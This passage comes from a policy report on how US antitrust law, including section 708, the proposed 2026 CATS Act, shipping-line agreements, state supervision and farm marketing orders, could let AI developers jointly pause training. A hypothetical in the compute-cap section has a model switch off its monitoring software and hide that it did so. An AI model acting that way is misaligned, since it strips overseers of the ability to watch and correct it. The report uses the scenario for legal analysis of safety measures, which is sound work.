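The oil companies responded much faster to the Suez crisis. Egypt nationalised the canal on 26 July 1956, and an emergency committee was in place within 15 days because the companies already had an approved agreement. During the emergency, from November to March, they supplied more than 90% of Europe's daily oil needs.

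Tanker owners went further, taking on an obligation to the government as well as agreeing to cooperate with one another. Their agreement dates from January 1951. In the version that Analytic Sciences describes, each owner contracted to provide ships whenever the Maritime Administration asked, in proportion to the tonnage the owner controlled. The government could also requisition ships if it needed them.

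### Why Congress narrowed the immunity

Emanuel Celler, a New York congressman who chaired the House Judiciary Committee, argued in 1955 that wartime cooperation had encouraged monopolies and that the antitrust immunity was no longer needed. Congress kept it but limited new agreements to military equipment. It also told the Attorney General to cancel any existing agreement whose harm to competition outweighed its value to defence.

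The number of agreements was already falling. Excluding small-business pools, it dropped from 34 active agreements in 1952 to four by 1970. Analytic Sciences attributes the decline mainly to the end of the war and to a change in military planning, which now assumed a short nuclear conflict with no time to mobilise industry. The 1969 amendment accidentally removed the 1955 limits, and almost no one noticed.

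Congress replaced the immunity with a defence in 1975, after the Arab oil embargo had made the public suspicious of the oil companies. It put new restrictions on the companies' agreement into an energy bill and copied them into the Defense Production Act in case that bill failed. The energy bill passed less than a week later and governed the oil agreement from then on. The restrictions stayed in the Defense Production Act and became the basis of the procedure an AI pause would have to follow today.

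### Medical supplies in the pandemic

President Trump delegated his section 708 powers to the health and homeland security departments on 27 March 2020, two weeks after he declared a national emergency over COVID-19. FEMA, part of Homeland Security, announced a public drafting meeting in *Meeting To Develop Pandemic Response; Voluntary Agreement* (2020), held it by telephone and internet on 21 May, and published the agreement on 17 August.

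Companies could then develop plans for making, allocating and distributing scarce supplies. FEMA (2020) announced the first plan, for protective equipment, in December 2020, more than eight months after Trump's order. Four more followed in May 2021, including one for test kits (FEMA, 2021). Another, in February 2022, covered moving medical supplies by different means of transport.

FEMA decided whom to invite. When AdvaMed, a trade group for medical device makers, asked to be included, the agency replied that it would invite relevant organisations "at the appropriate time", according to MedTech Dive. Companies could withdraw under a clause in FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement, Manufacture and Distribution of Critical Healthcare Resources*, and the agency's general rules require only written notice. A distributor that disliked its share of the supplies could therefore have left instead of accepting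 it.

The agreement came too late to help with the shortages of spring 2020. Its later effect is hard to measure, partly because the government was also using compulsory powers, such as when Trump had directed officials to make General Motors produce ventilators. FEMA was still holding meetings in January 2025, when it opened the first hour of a meeting to the public and reserved the second hour for signatories.

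### Nuclear fuel

The United States depends heavily on foreign enriched uranium, as the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Establish New Consortium for Nuclear Fuel Supply Chain* explains. In May 2025 Trump ordered the Energy Secretary to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies. Nuclear News' *DOE-NE opens comments on new fuel consortium agreements* (2025) reports that the department formed a consortium in August, published a draft agreement on 17 November and allowed one week for comments.

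The consortium covers every stage of the fuel supply, from mining uranium to reprocessing used fuel. According to Haynes Boone's *The DOE's Proposed Nuclear Fuel Cycle Consortium* (2025), membership is open to domestic companies with relevant expertise or resources, and the antitrust protection covers what members do under approved plans of action.

The Justice Department published its notice on the first agreement on 19 December 2025, about seven months after Trump's order. It approved a revised agreement and related plans on 23 April 2026, according to its press release. The department said it would lead the monitoring with the FTC and the Energy Department. The consortium has since begun work on expanding the fuel supply, but new mines and enrichment plants take years to build, so it is too early to judge the results.

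According to the December notice in the Federal Register (2025), the department has delegated the Attorney General's decisions under section 708 to the head of its Antitrust Division. For an AI pause, Woodward would therefore make the finding of necessity himself instead of just advising on it.

### Munitions

Trump's finding of 11 June 2026 refers to "systemic constraints" in the munitions industry. Michael Cadenazzi, who runs industrial policy at the Pentagon, said he wanted to describe supply problems to manufacturers and let them "work together, essentially collude" (Roque 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). Competitors might, for instance, share information about their suppliers or plan a joint response to a shortage of parts that take a long time to make.

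Cadenazzi was openly describing conduct that would be legally dangerous without section 708. But he wanted manufacturers to cooperate to raise output. When he spoke, the Pentagon still had to draft an agreement and get it approved.

### Speed, supervision and voluntariness

| Agreement | Time to set up | Official presence | Hold on participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit, 1951 | 80 days from the first meeting | Federal Reserve governor as chair | Persuasion only |
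| Oil, 1951 and 1956 | Two to three months after the strike in Iran; 15 days after the Suez nationalisation | Industry chair in 1951; an official at every meeting under the 1953 terms | No known penalties |
| Tankers, 1951 | Under five months from the Act's passage | Maritime Administration employee as chair, in the 1985 version | Contract to supply ships |
| Medical supplies, 2020 | Under five months from Trump's order; almost four more for the first plan | Federal employee at every meeting | Could leave on written notice |
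| Nuclear fuel, 2025–26 | Seven months to the first agreement; 11 to the revised agreement and plans | Federal employee at every meeting | No known penalties |
| Munitions, 2026 | No agreement yet at the time of the finding, after nine months' preparation | Federal employee required at every meeting | None yet |

Officials took almost five months to produce the pandemic agreement and seven months to produce the first nuclear-fuel agreement, even though both had the President's support. If an AI agreement took as long after a dangerous model appeared, rivals might build similar models before the pause began. The Suez case suggests that companies can act within weeks if they already have an agreement.

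In the 1950s the Attorney General did not want competitors to keep meeting when there was no emergency, and in 1958 the government put the tanker agreement on standby. Developers could likewise sign a pause agreement and not meet again until a model failed a test, but they would still need to test the monitoring equipment in the meantime.

The early record on supervision is mixed. In 1951 the Justice Department complained that some industry advisory committees, which worked under a different section of the Act and had no immunity, were meeting without a government chairman and making decisions that belonged to officials. The current rules for section 708 meetings are stricter, but officials who attend them can't supervise what competitors say to each other elsewhere. AI developers would also discuss technical matters that few officials understand, so the sponsor would need its own experts.

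The government appears never to have fined a company for leaving or breaking one of these agreements. This may partly be because most participants had commercial reasons to cooperate. Arms makers wanted contracts, and oil companies wanted to keep their customers supplied. An AI developer in a pause, however, would have a commercial reason to leave, especially if a rival outside the agreement was catching up.

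The tanker contracts show that a participant in a section 708 agreement can also take on a binding duty, so a sponsor might ask developers to sign similar contracts requiring a pause. But the government could requisition ships if tanker owners did not cooperate, whereas no existing law clearly allows it to order a developer to stop training a model.

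## The 2026 bills that would exempt agreed delays

Under section 708, developers would need a presidential finding, supervised meetings and the Attorney General's approval before they could pause together. In summer 2026, members of Congress proposed two texts that would require only a written notice. Both explicitly protect delays to AI training, so companies would not have to argue that a law about expanding production also covers agreements to produce less.

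Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, filed his proposal on 18 June as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would have added it to the annual defence policy bill. Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), or CATS Act, on 23 July. Latta is also one of the CATS Act's two lead sponsors in the House.

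Both texts follow the 2015 cybersecurity law in listing conduct that "shall not be considered a violation of any provision of the antitrust laws". They also use its definition of those laws, which includes state antitrust statutes that are consistent with the federal ones. The exemption would therefore protect against antitrust claims by subscribers and state attorneys general as well as federal agencies, although plaintiffs could still try consumer protection claims.

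### What the exemption covers

Each text has an information clause and a delay clause. The information clause lets companies exchange information about a listed security risk, or assistance with it, without notifying anyone. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and staff, so a developer could lend engineers to a rival whose model had failed a test.

The delay clause covers "delaying or otherwise limiting the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI. The companies' purpose must be to reduce a listed risk, which both texts define as the potential for AI to do at least one of six things:

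1. Substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon.
2. Disrupt critical infrastructure, or make its operators lose control of it, with serious consequences for security or public health.
3. Substantially reduce people's ability to monitor, control or shut down the AI.
4. Improve itself, or help other AI improve without human direction, in a way that risks one of the outcomes above.
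5. Be stolen, developed or used by a "covered nation" (China, Russia, Iran or North Korea) in a way that significantly threatens national security.
6. Be vulnerable to unauthorised access, such as theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

Items 3 and 4 cover the fears behind the July open letter. Developers worried about loss of control could name the risk themselves, without the presidential finding that section 708 requires. The word "potential" sets no minimum probability for that risk.

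### Notice and secrecy

Before the delay, the companies must send the government a written notice stating the specific risk and the scope of the restriction. There is no waiting period, and officials do not have to reply. Developers could file the notice and stop training on the same day, whereas a business review letter could take months.

The exemption would be quick because no official would have to find that the delay is necessary or that a milder agreement would fail. The government's silence would not mean that it approves.

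The government must keep the notice secret, and officials may use it only in connection with an injunction. Secrecy makes sense because a notice might describe a weakness that hackers could exploit, but it also means customers might never learn that rival companies had agreed to hold back their models. By contrast, research ventures that give notice under the NCRPA become public. Neither bill clearly prevents a plaintiff who suspects a pause from demanding the companies' own copies of the notice in a lawsuit.

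### Proving an exclusive purpose

The exemption is an affirmative defence. A company must prove by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that it acted in good faith and for the exclusive purpose the clause describes. Both texts still allow other purposes that make up no more than an "insubstantial part".

This may be the hardest condition for a pause to meet. Under the 2026 texts the company has to prove that its motive was good, whereas under section 708 the plaintiff has to prove that it was bad. A pause always has commercial benefits, since it saves money on training and extends the life of existing models. A jury might infer that the company paused for those benefits.

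The defence is also all or nothing. If customers can prove the $1 billion loss from the earlier NCRPA example, a company pays nothing if it proves its purpose and $3 billion before legal fees if it doesn't. Felstead's proposed change to the NCRPA would limit the damages for a qualifying pause to about $1.125 billion with interest. If the customers would otherwise win, the 2026 texts are cheaper for companies on average only when the chance of failing the purpose test is below 37.5% (1.125 ÷ 3).

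### Where the two texts differ

| | Latta's amendment | CATS Act |
|---|---|---|
| Protected conduct | Exchanging information or assistance to coordinate strategies for a delay | Coordinating, or entering into agreements, to delay |
| Who receives the notice | The Attorney General and the FTC | The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division |
| Who can seek an injunction | The Attorney General or the FTC | The Attorney General |
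| Grounds for an injunction | The agency determines that the companies lack good faith or are "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts" | The companies fail to prove their defence, or the Attorney General shows that the delay probably increases overall risk |

The difference in what conduct is protected could decide whether a pause is legal. Read literally, Latta's delay clause protects the talks in which companies work out a pause, but it may not protect the pause itself. Companies could argue that it does, because the notice has to describe a "proposed restriction", which would make little sense if the exemption covered only talks. A judge might well accept that argument, but judges read antitrust exemptions narrowly.

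Schiff and Banks used almost the same wording as Latta in a Senate amendment that the *Congressional Record* (2026) printed on 13 July. Ten days later, their bill referred to agreements instead. If Congress enacted Latta's version, a plaintiff could cite this change as evidence that the older wording did not cover agreements.

The bills' injunction clauses also give the government very different powers. Under Latta's amendment, the exemption no longer applies once the Attorney General or the FTC "determines" that the companies are acting in bad faith or unreasonably. The exemption seems to be lost in every kind of case, so private plaintiffs could use the determination to claim triple damages. Companies could ask a court to review it, but a pause would still depend heavily on officials such as Ferguson, who is hostile to an exemption.

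To end an agreed delay under the CATS Act, the Attorney General has to prove in court that it is "reasonably likely to result in an overall increase" in the listed risks. Even if he succeeds, companies that have proved their purpose keep their defence against damages. The listed risks include dangerous AI development by China, so he could argue that an American pause lets Chinese developers get ahead. An administration opposed to a slowdown could make this case against almost any pause, but the argument would be weaker against a short delay to fix a dangerous fault than against a long general halt.

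### A six-month cap on training compute

Suppose developer A's new model fails a safety test by switching off the software that monitors it and hiding what it has done. A and two rivals, B and C, agree that for six months none of them will start a training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computing power. They notify the government and begin the pause. Customers find out and sue.

A's failed test fits the third listed risk well. The customers would argue that the cap is too broad, because B's and C's models passed the test and the cap stops every large training run, including runs that don't use the method that caused the fault. Neither text expressly requires a narrow restriction, so breadth alone would not defeat the exemption, but it could suggest another motive.

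The CATS Act protects an agreement to limit training, which clearly includes a cap on computing power. Under Latta's amendment, the customers would argue that the exemption covered the companies' meetings but not the cap.

The customers would also examine the notice. If the companies talked for two weeks before filing it, the notice would still be on time under the CATS Act as long as it arrived before the cap started. Latta's amendment requires "prior" notice without saying what it must precede, so the customers could argue that it had to come before the talks. That reading would make the clause nearly useless, because companies can't describe a cap they have not yet discussed. The customers would have a better argument if the companies extended the cap from six months to nine without a new notice, since the last three months would probably fall outside the exemption.

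The companies would be most vulnerable to a challenge to their purpose. Suppose A repairs the fault after two months but the cap stays in place for six. The customers would ask why the cap lasted another four months. They would also look for evidence such as a message in which C's finance chief welcomes the savings on computing. Each company has to prove that its own actions had the right purpose, so C's message might not defeat A's defence, but the customers would argue that it showed the purpose of the joint plan. The companies could lower the risk by ending the cap when independent testers accepted the repair, and by recording their reasons at the time.

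The three companies would probably exchange computing logs to check compliance with the cap. A company that receives information must use it only for security purposes and have reasonable internal controls on other uses. If C's sales team used A's logs to predict when A would launch its next model, C would apparently lose its protection for the cap as well as for the logs.

In the third month, a Chinese developer releases a model stronger than any of theirs. Under the CATS Act, the Attorney General could ask a court to end the cap, arguing that it now increases overall risk. Under Latta's amendment, the FTC could say the cap had become unreasonable once A had repaired its model.

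In the fourth month, B starts a training run above the cap. Under the CATS Act, A and C could probably sue B for breach if the three had signed a binding contract, since antitrust law would no longer make the contract void. Neither bill itself gives them a right to sue. B wouldn't have to tell the government that it had stopped complying, and the notice it filed at the start only described the pause without committing B to it.

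### What the texts leave out

Neither text contains any of the following:

- **A duty to keep the agreement.** A company can leave whenever its contract allows, or break the contract and pay whatever damages a court awards.
- **A monitor.** Without the official supervision that section 708 requires, the companies would have to arrange and pay for any checks themselves.
- **A time limit.** The notice must give the "scope" of the restriction, which may include its length, but the companies could choose ten years. The exemption doesn't expire either.
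- **A rule for outsiders.** Developers that do not sign may carry on, and signatories do not have to admit anyone who wants to join.

The bills are also unclear about whose AI the companies may limit. The delay clause applies to "artificial intelligence" in general, not just the companies' own models. If the three developers and a cloud provider agreed not to rent chips to a start-up they considered reckless, they might claim that the clause covers their agreement because it would limit the start-up's training.

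The bills' ban on boycotts, price fixing and market division applies only to the information clause. Senator Jim Banks's office (2026) nevertheless presents it as a safeguard on the whole bill in *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies*. A price agreement would still not qualify for the delay exemption, because it does not limit AI in order to reduce a risk. A boycott of a supposedly dangerous rival is a harder case, where the only clear obstacles would be the purpose test and the government's power to seek an injunction.

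### Supporters and opponents

*Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026) lists seven more House cosponsors, five Republicans and two Democrats, and 14 endorsing organisations. The endorsers include the Future of Life Institute (which called for a pause in 2023), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the America First Policy Institute and a software industry association. Google is the only frontier developer among them.

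Most of the supporters' arguments were about Chinese theft of American models. The title of Schiff's announcement refers to distillation. His office said the delay clause covers the "deployment of high-risk AI models", but the bill also covers training and doesn't limit the clause to high-risk models. Neither Banks's announcement nor the endorsements that the two offices published mentioned delays. Gail Slater, who headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division in 2025, approved of the exemption, although many antitrust officials oppose one. She said it minimised the competition risk of "information sharing between rivals", but she did not say whether she also approved of a joint pause.

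Opposition grew in September, after Amodei's essay, and mostly targeted the general idea of a waiver. According to Mondaq, former FTC chair Lina Khan argued that existing laws were enough to deal with dangerous products. *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* (PYMNTS) reports that some smaller technology companies questioned whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. These requests make it harder to present the CATS Act as a measure against Chinese espionage.

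### In and out of the defence bill

Supporters tried to attach the exemption to the defence bill because Congress passes one every year, which gives a measure inside it a much better chance of becoming law than a separate bill. Latta submitted his amendment to the House Rules Committee, which decides which amendments reach the floor. Schiff and Banks filed theirs to the Senate's version on 13 July, where it was "ordered to lie on the table", meaning that senators could call it up later. The next day a motion to begin debate on the Senate bill failed because it received 50 votes to 46 and needed 60. MeriTalk attributes the Democrats' opposition to the conflict with Iran and the bill's cost, not to AI.

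According to *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026), senators had secured a narrow exemption in the defence legislation earlier in the year. They apparently lost it in negotiations before her report of 17 September.

In early December, congressional leaders were preparing to release the final defence package. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that they had cleared three measures on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China for inclusion. The antitrust exemption was not among them. This is weak evidence that leaders left it out, since the report was about chips, but there is no public sign that they put it back.

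Another route was a combined AI bill. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who cosponsors the CATS Act, said in September that the House could merge parts of a separate AI package for a floor vote in December. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the package's bills had reached the floor by then.

### Prospects in the new Congress

If Congress does not pass the CATS Act before this session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again. In the next Congress, Democrats will control the House by at least 259 seats to 173 and the Senate by 56 to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*), so Schiff will be in the majority. George Whitesides, the Democrat who leads the House effort with Latta, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican cosponsor, are two of the three co-chairs of a new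 AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members.

A bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would have to win Republican support and President Trump's signature. The part about sharing information about threats seems likely to win both. The delay clause would be easy to drop, since few of the bill's supporters have defended it in public and Trump has rejected calls for a slowdown.

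Many members of the new majority also prefer compulsory rules. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a bill by Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar that would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a developer's work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". Lau and colleagues report that Lori Trahan, a Democrat who cosponsors the CATS Act, is rewriting that bill and may go ahead without Obernolte. If Congress gave the Secretary this power, developers would need an exemption mainly for joint pauses that began before a danger was imminent, or that covered models the Secretary had not suspended work on.

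## Agreements supervised by a regulator: ocean shipping and the states

The 2026 bills would not require any official to check what developers did after they sent in their notice. Under two older parts of US law, firms keep their protection only while a public authority supervises them. One covers international shipping lines, and the other covers industries that a state government has chosen to regulate.

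### How shipping lines get their exemption

Most large container lines belong to alliances, whose members share space on one another's ships and plan routes and sailings together. Maersk and Hapag-Lloyd run the Gemini Cooperation, while ONE, HMM and Yang Ming run the Premier Alliance, according to PortNews' *Maersk and ONE could form first global alliance for north-south container shipping* (2026). Members usually set their own prices but decide together how many ships will sail. Developers in a pause would also set their own prices but agree on how much to train.

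The Shipping Act of 1984 requires shipping lines to file certain agreements with the Federal Maritime Commission (FMC), an independent agency. The filing rules on govinfo cover agreements to fix rates, share traffic or limit the number of voyages. If an agreement is oral, the lines must file a detailed memorandum of it.

If several shipping lines file an agreement on 4 January, the U.S. Code (2023) gives the FMC a week to send a notice to the *Federal Register* and invite comments. The agreement normally takes effect on 18 February, the 45th day after filing. If the FMC asks for more information, a new 45-day period begins once the lines have answered in full. The lines can request a shorter wait, but it must last at least 14 days from publication of the notice.

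An agreement filed with the FMC takes effect without approval if the agency does not act, and federal antitrust law then no longer applies to it. The exemption, as published on govinfo, also covers shipping lines that reasonably believed they were acting under a filed agreement, and removing it later does not expose them to antitrust liability for the earlier period. Customers cannot claim triple damages for conduct that the Shipping Act prohibits, so they have to complain to the FMC. AI developers with this kind of exemption would face much less legal risk than under section 708 or the CATS Act, where they would have to prove a defence.

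### Departing from the filed terms

In return, lines must follow the agreements they filed. The prohibitions on govinfo make it unlawful to operate under an agreement that has not taken effect, or to depart from its terms. In 2026 the maximum penalty is $74,943 for a knowing and willful violation and $14,988 for any other, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *shipping penalties unchanged for 2026*. Each day of a continuing violation counts separately, so a willful violation lasting a year could cost about $27 million. Under the penalty rules on govinfo, the FMC can also have a line's ships refused clearance if the line withholds information the agency has subpoenaed.

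A similar rule for AI would make secret training during a filed pause an offence against the public as well as a breach of contract. Under section 708, a company that breaks the agreement loses only its legal defence.

The rules are weaker when shipping lines file an agreement and follow it, but the agreement harms customers. If the FMC concludes that an agreement is likely to reduce competition and so unreasonably cut service or raise costs, it can only ask a federal court for an injunction. Under the text on govinfo, the FMC bears the burden of proof and no one else may join the case.

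The Federal Maritime Commission (FMC) can cancel or modify an agreement that violates the Act. Its *Order on Investigation* (2026) cancelled parts of an agreement filed by the World Shipping Council, whose members operate about 90% of the world's liner services. The order cancelled clauses on competition law, treaties and trade association work because they had little to do with running ships, but found that cooperation on safety probably qualified. According to PortNews' *US regulator forces World Shipping Council to narrow carrier cooperation pact*, the council filed a narrower agreement in October, which still forbids its 21 participating lines to discuss capacity.

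That agreement took effect automatically in November 2020, and the FMC did not start its investigation until June 2025. An overbroad pause agreement could last just as long if it could take effect through a regulator's silence.

### The MSC and ZIM case

On 2 December 2026 the FMC ordered two lines, MSC and ZIM, to explain why it should not fine them. They had filed a cooperation agreement in November 2024, but according to MarineLink's *FMC Questions MSC, ZIM Over Shipping Agreement Disclosures* (2026), they had also signed a broader master agreement that September and never filed it separately. The FMC thinks a clause in the master agreement, a right of first refusal over changes in the number of services, allowed the lines to cut capacity in ways the filed agreement did not.

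PortNews' *MSC and ZIM face US enforcement action over allegedly unfiled shipping agreement* (2026) reports that the FMC learned of the master agreement only in September 2026, more than a year after it began monitoring the lines. Some of the lines' reports on cancelled sailings also carried backdated filing dates. The lines blame operational difficulties and ambiguous rules. They have until 2 February 2027 to respond, and the FMC has not found a violation.

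If the allegations are true, the shipping lines kept a side agreement from a regulator that was already receiving their reports. A regulator supervising a pause would have to look for side agreements too, and for signatories that secretly train models. Rivals would have strong reason to report secret training but none to report a side deal that profited all of them, so the regulator would need its own way of finding such deals.

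The case will also show how severely the FMC is willing to punish this kind of breach, on which there is little recent evidence. The penalties that the law firm Jones Walker lists for 2026 concern the treatment of customers. They include $22.67 million against MSC for its billing, a penalty that is still open to further review.

### What the alliances have done to prices and service

In 2018 the International Transport Forum, an intergovernmental research body, concluded that alliances had helped shipping lines cut costs by filling larger ships, but had also contributed to less frequent services, fewer direct connections between ports and less reliable schedules.

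The FMC investigated after freight rates rose sharply during the pandemic. In 2022 it attributed the rise mainly to a surge in demand and found that the shipping lines were still competing. The agency was partly judging its own supervision, but rates fell steeply later that year under the same alliances, which supports its conclusion.

The evidence on service is more worrying for a pause. Shipping customers can count cancelled sailings. A regulator would find it hard to measure what AI users were losing under a pause, even if subscription prices stayed the same, because nobody would know how much the skipped training runs would have improved the models.

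### When a state supervises competitors

The other model is the state-action doctrine, under which federal antitrust law does not apply to restraints that a state imposes as its own policy. The Supreme Court established it in *Parker v. Brown* (1943), which concerned a California programme to support raisin prices. Growers could sell only 30% of their crop freely and had to hand over the rest to be held off the ordinary market. Growers proposed the programme and voted on it, but a state commission had to approve it and the state enforced it. The Court held that Congress had not meant the Sherman Act to restrain a state's own actions, but added that a state cannot protect private firms simply by authorising them to violate the Act.

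The raisin programme limited output, as a pause would. The doctrine can therefore protect the kind of agreement that is hardest to defend under the rule of reason.

In *California Retail Liquor Dealers v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980) the Court set two conditions for private firms that claim this protection:

1. The state has clearly expressed a policy of replacing competition with the restraint.
2. The state actively supervises the restraint.

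The case began when a wholesaler sold 27 cases of wine below the producer's set price. California law required wholesalers to follow such prices, so the state's policy was clear. But no official reviewed whether the prices were reasonable, and the Court refused to let a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" protect private price fixing.

*FTC v. Ticor Title Insurance* (1992) concerned insurers that filed joint rates, which took effect unless state officials objected in time. The Court held that the officials' power to object did not shield the insurers from antitrust law if the officials didn't use it. A state therefore could not exempt agreements by copying the Shipping Act's 45-day rule and relying on its officials' silence. Congress could, because it can exempt any conduct from its own antitrust laws.

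*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) shows who may supervise. Practising dentists held six of the board's eight seats, and the board sent at least 47 letters telling non-dentists and their suppliers to stop selling teeth whitening. The Court held that the board, though a state agency, still needed active supervision because members of the trade it regulated controlled it. A supervisor must review the substance of a decision, be able to veto or modify it, and not compete in the market itself. A state AI board run by engineers from the leading laboratories would fail this test.

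### A pause under state law

California's 2025 law on frontier AI would not protect a pause. It requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not provide for limits on competition between them.

A state would need a statute that expressly allows competing developers to limit training or release together when a specified danger arises. Participation could be voluntary, since in 1985 the Supreme Court accepted state policies that permitted truckers to set rates jointly but did not require it. A state agency would then have to examine each proposed pause, approve or change it in a reasoned decision, and keep checking that it was still justified. If the agency approved a 90-day pause and the developers extended it by 90 days without a new decision, the extension would probably not be exempt from antitrust law.

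Some states already use the doctrine to allow hospital mergers in return for supervision of prices and quality. FTC staff reported in 2022 that several of these mergers had led to higher prices, and that the increases could be larger once a state stopped supervising. The FTC opposes such arrangements, so it is not a neutral judge, but its findings suggest that states can struggle to sustain supervision.

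California seems the natural state to try this, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there. But the doctrine limits only federal antitrust law, so Texas could still sue under its own statute if the pause harmed Texan subscribers. A California agency would also have trouble inspecting data centres in other states, although it could make access a condition of approval.

Opponents might argue that a single state has no right to hold back a national industry. The Court rejected a similar objection in *Parker*, even though at least 90% of California's raisins left the state. But later judges have been stricter about state laws that burden interstate trade, and a pause would affect far more of the economy than the raisin program did.

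Congress could override any such scheme, because the doctrine is an interpretation of the Sherman Act, not a constitutional right of the states. It could forbid joint pauses directly, or bar states from regulating frontier AI, which would end the supervision that the protection depends on. The President cannot repeal a state law by himself, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

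### The powers an AI regulator would need

Together, the shipping rules and the state-action cases suggest what a regulator of a pause would have to be able to do.

| Power | Precedent | Use in a pause |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the complete terms | Shipping lines must file even oral agreements | Identify side deals that the filing does not cover |
| Approve by a reasoned decision | *Midcal* and *Ticor* | Prevent a pause from starting or continuing by default |
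| Demand reports and inspect | The FMC's subpoenas and regular reports | Check computing logs and visit data centres |
| Employ independent technical staff | The *Dental Examiners* rule on who may supervise | Judge the danger without relying on the developers |
| Modify the terms | The FMC's orders and *Dental Examiners* | Narrow a pause once a developer has repaired the fault |
| End the agreement | The FMC's power to cancel or seek an injunction | Restore competition when the danger has passed |
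| Stop and punish a breach | Daily fines under the Shipping Act | Halt a signatory's secret training run |

At least one court has accepted a fairly intrusive reporting duty. In March 2026 a federal appeals court upheld an FMC rule that requires shipping lines to submit a yearly document on their pricing strategies and services, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Court Upholds FMC Rule on Carrier Refusals to Deal* (2026). AI developers' computing logs would be more sensitive, and the regulator would have to keep them from rivals.

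Finding qualified staff would be harder. The FMC can compare a filed schedule with the ships that actually sail, but observing a training run requires access to the computers and the skill to interpret the activity on them. Many of the people who have both work for the developers or own shares in them. Borrowing them would be cheap, but in a state scheme it could remove the pause's antitrust protection.

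The regulator would also need secure funding. According to Holland & Knight's *Congress Eyes Legislation To Reauthorize The Federal Maritime Commission* (2026), Congress gave the FMC $40 million for the 2026 fiscal year, and a government shutdown stopped most of its work for 43 days. If developers needed approval to extend a pause during a shutdown, they would have to resume training or continue the pause without antitrust protection.

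The FMC's fines might face a constitutional challenge. The shipping line OOCL sued in May 2026 after an FMC judge awarded a customer about $45.6 million. Liskow & Lewis' *Constitutional Challenge To The FMC* (2026) explains OOCL's argument that the FMC's in-house judges are too well protected from dismissal by the President. Courts in the same federal circuit have granted injunctions against other agencies on that argument. Congress could avoid the problem by having an AI regulator seek penalties in an ordinary federal court.

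The Shipping Act's rules on leaving an agreement would also need to change. Congress worried mainly that shipping lines would cooperate too much, so it made their agreements easy to leave. Any member of a conference, a group of lines that sets common rates, can withdraw on reasonable notice without penalty, and can offer its own rate on five days' notice. A developer with the same rights could announce on Monday that it would resume training on Saturday, and the regulator could not fine it. A statute for pauses would have to require much longer notice, or let developers leave only when the regulator agreed that the danger had passed.

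## Agreements extended to firms that never signed

Federal and state governments have several times extended industry agreements to firms that never signed them. California's raisin programme, for example, bound growers who had voted against it, whereas a shipping line that stays out of an alliance can sail as often as it likes. The main American examples are farm marketing orders, the industrial codes of 1933 and the tobacco settlement of 1998.

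### Marketing agreements and marketing orders

The Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937 lets the Secretary of Agriculture steady the markets for milk, fruit, vegetables and some other farm goods. It regulates "handlers", the firms that buy, pack or process these goods, not growers as such.

The Secretary can enter into a marketing agreement with handlers or issue a marketing order. An agreement is a contract that binds only those who sign it, and the U.S. Code's *Title 7—Agriculture* exempts it from the antitrust laws. An order is a regulation that binds every handler in its area. It can cap the total quantity that handlers sell and divide the cap among them according to their past shipments.

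An order goes through the following steps, according to the U.S. Code and the National Agricultural Law Center's *Federal Marketing Orders and Agreements*:

1. **Hearing.** Officials investigate a proposal, announce a public hearing at least 15 days ahead, and then publish a recommended decision.
2. **Handlers' signatures.** Handlers of at least half the crop by volume sign an agreement with the same terms as the order. For California citrus the threshold is 80%.
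3. **Growers' vote.** Two-thirds of the growers approve, counted either by number or by volume. For California citrus, the threshold by number is three-quarters.

The Secretary of Agriculture can issue an order without the handlers' agreement if they refuse to sign. He must find that their refusal obstructs the Act's policy and that an order is the only practical way to advance growers' interests, and the growers must still approve it. When New York's milk dealers refused to sign an agreement in the 1930s, the Secretary put an order to a vote of dairy farmers, who approved it by the required two-thirds. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the order in *United States v. Rock Royal Co-operative* (1939).

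The voting rules favour large growers. If 10 of 100 growers produce 70% of a crop, those 10 can approve an order over the objections of the other 90, because they have two-thirds of the volume. The 90 cannot force the Secretary to end it, because that takes a majority of growers who also produce more than half the crop.

A handler who violates an order faces a criminal fine of $50 to $5,000 or a civil penalty of up to $1,000, and each day counts as a separate violation. At the statutory maximum of $5,000 a day, a year of violations would cost about $1.8 million. That might deter a fruit packer, but not a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run.

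Congress also applied some of these rules to imports. When an order regulates the grade, size or quality of certain crops, imports of those crops must meet the same or comparable rules, according to an archived U.S. Department of Agriculture guide. The law, *Import prohibitions on specified foreign produce* in the U.S. Code, refers to quality terms of this kind and not to limits on quantity. An AI law on the same pattern could require foreign models to pass the same tests as American models, but it would not hold foreign developers to the same cap on training.

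### The raisin case

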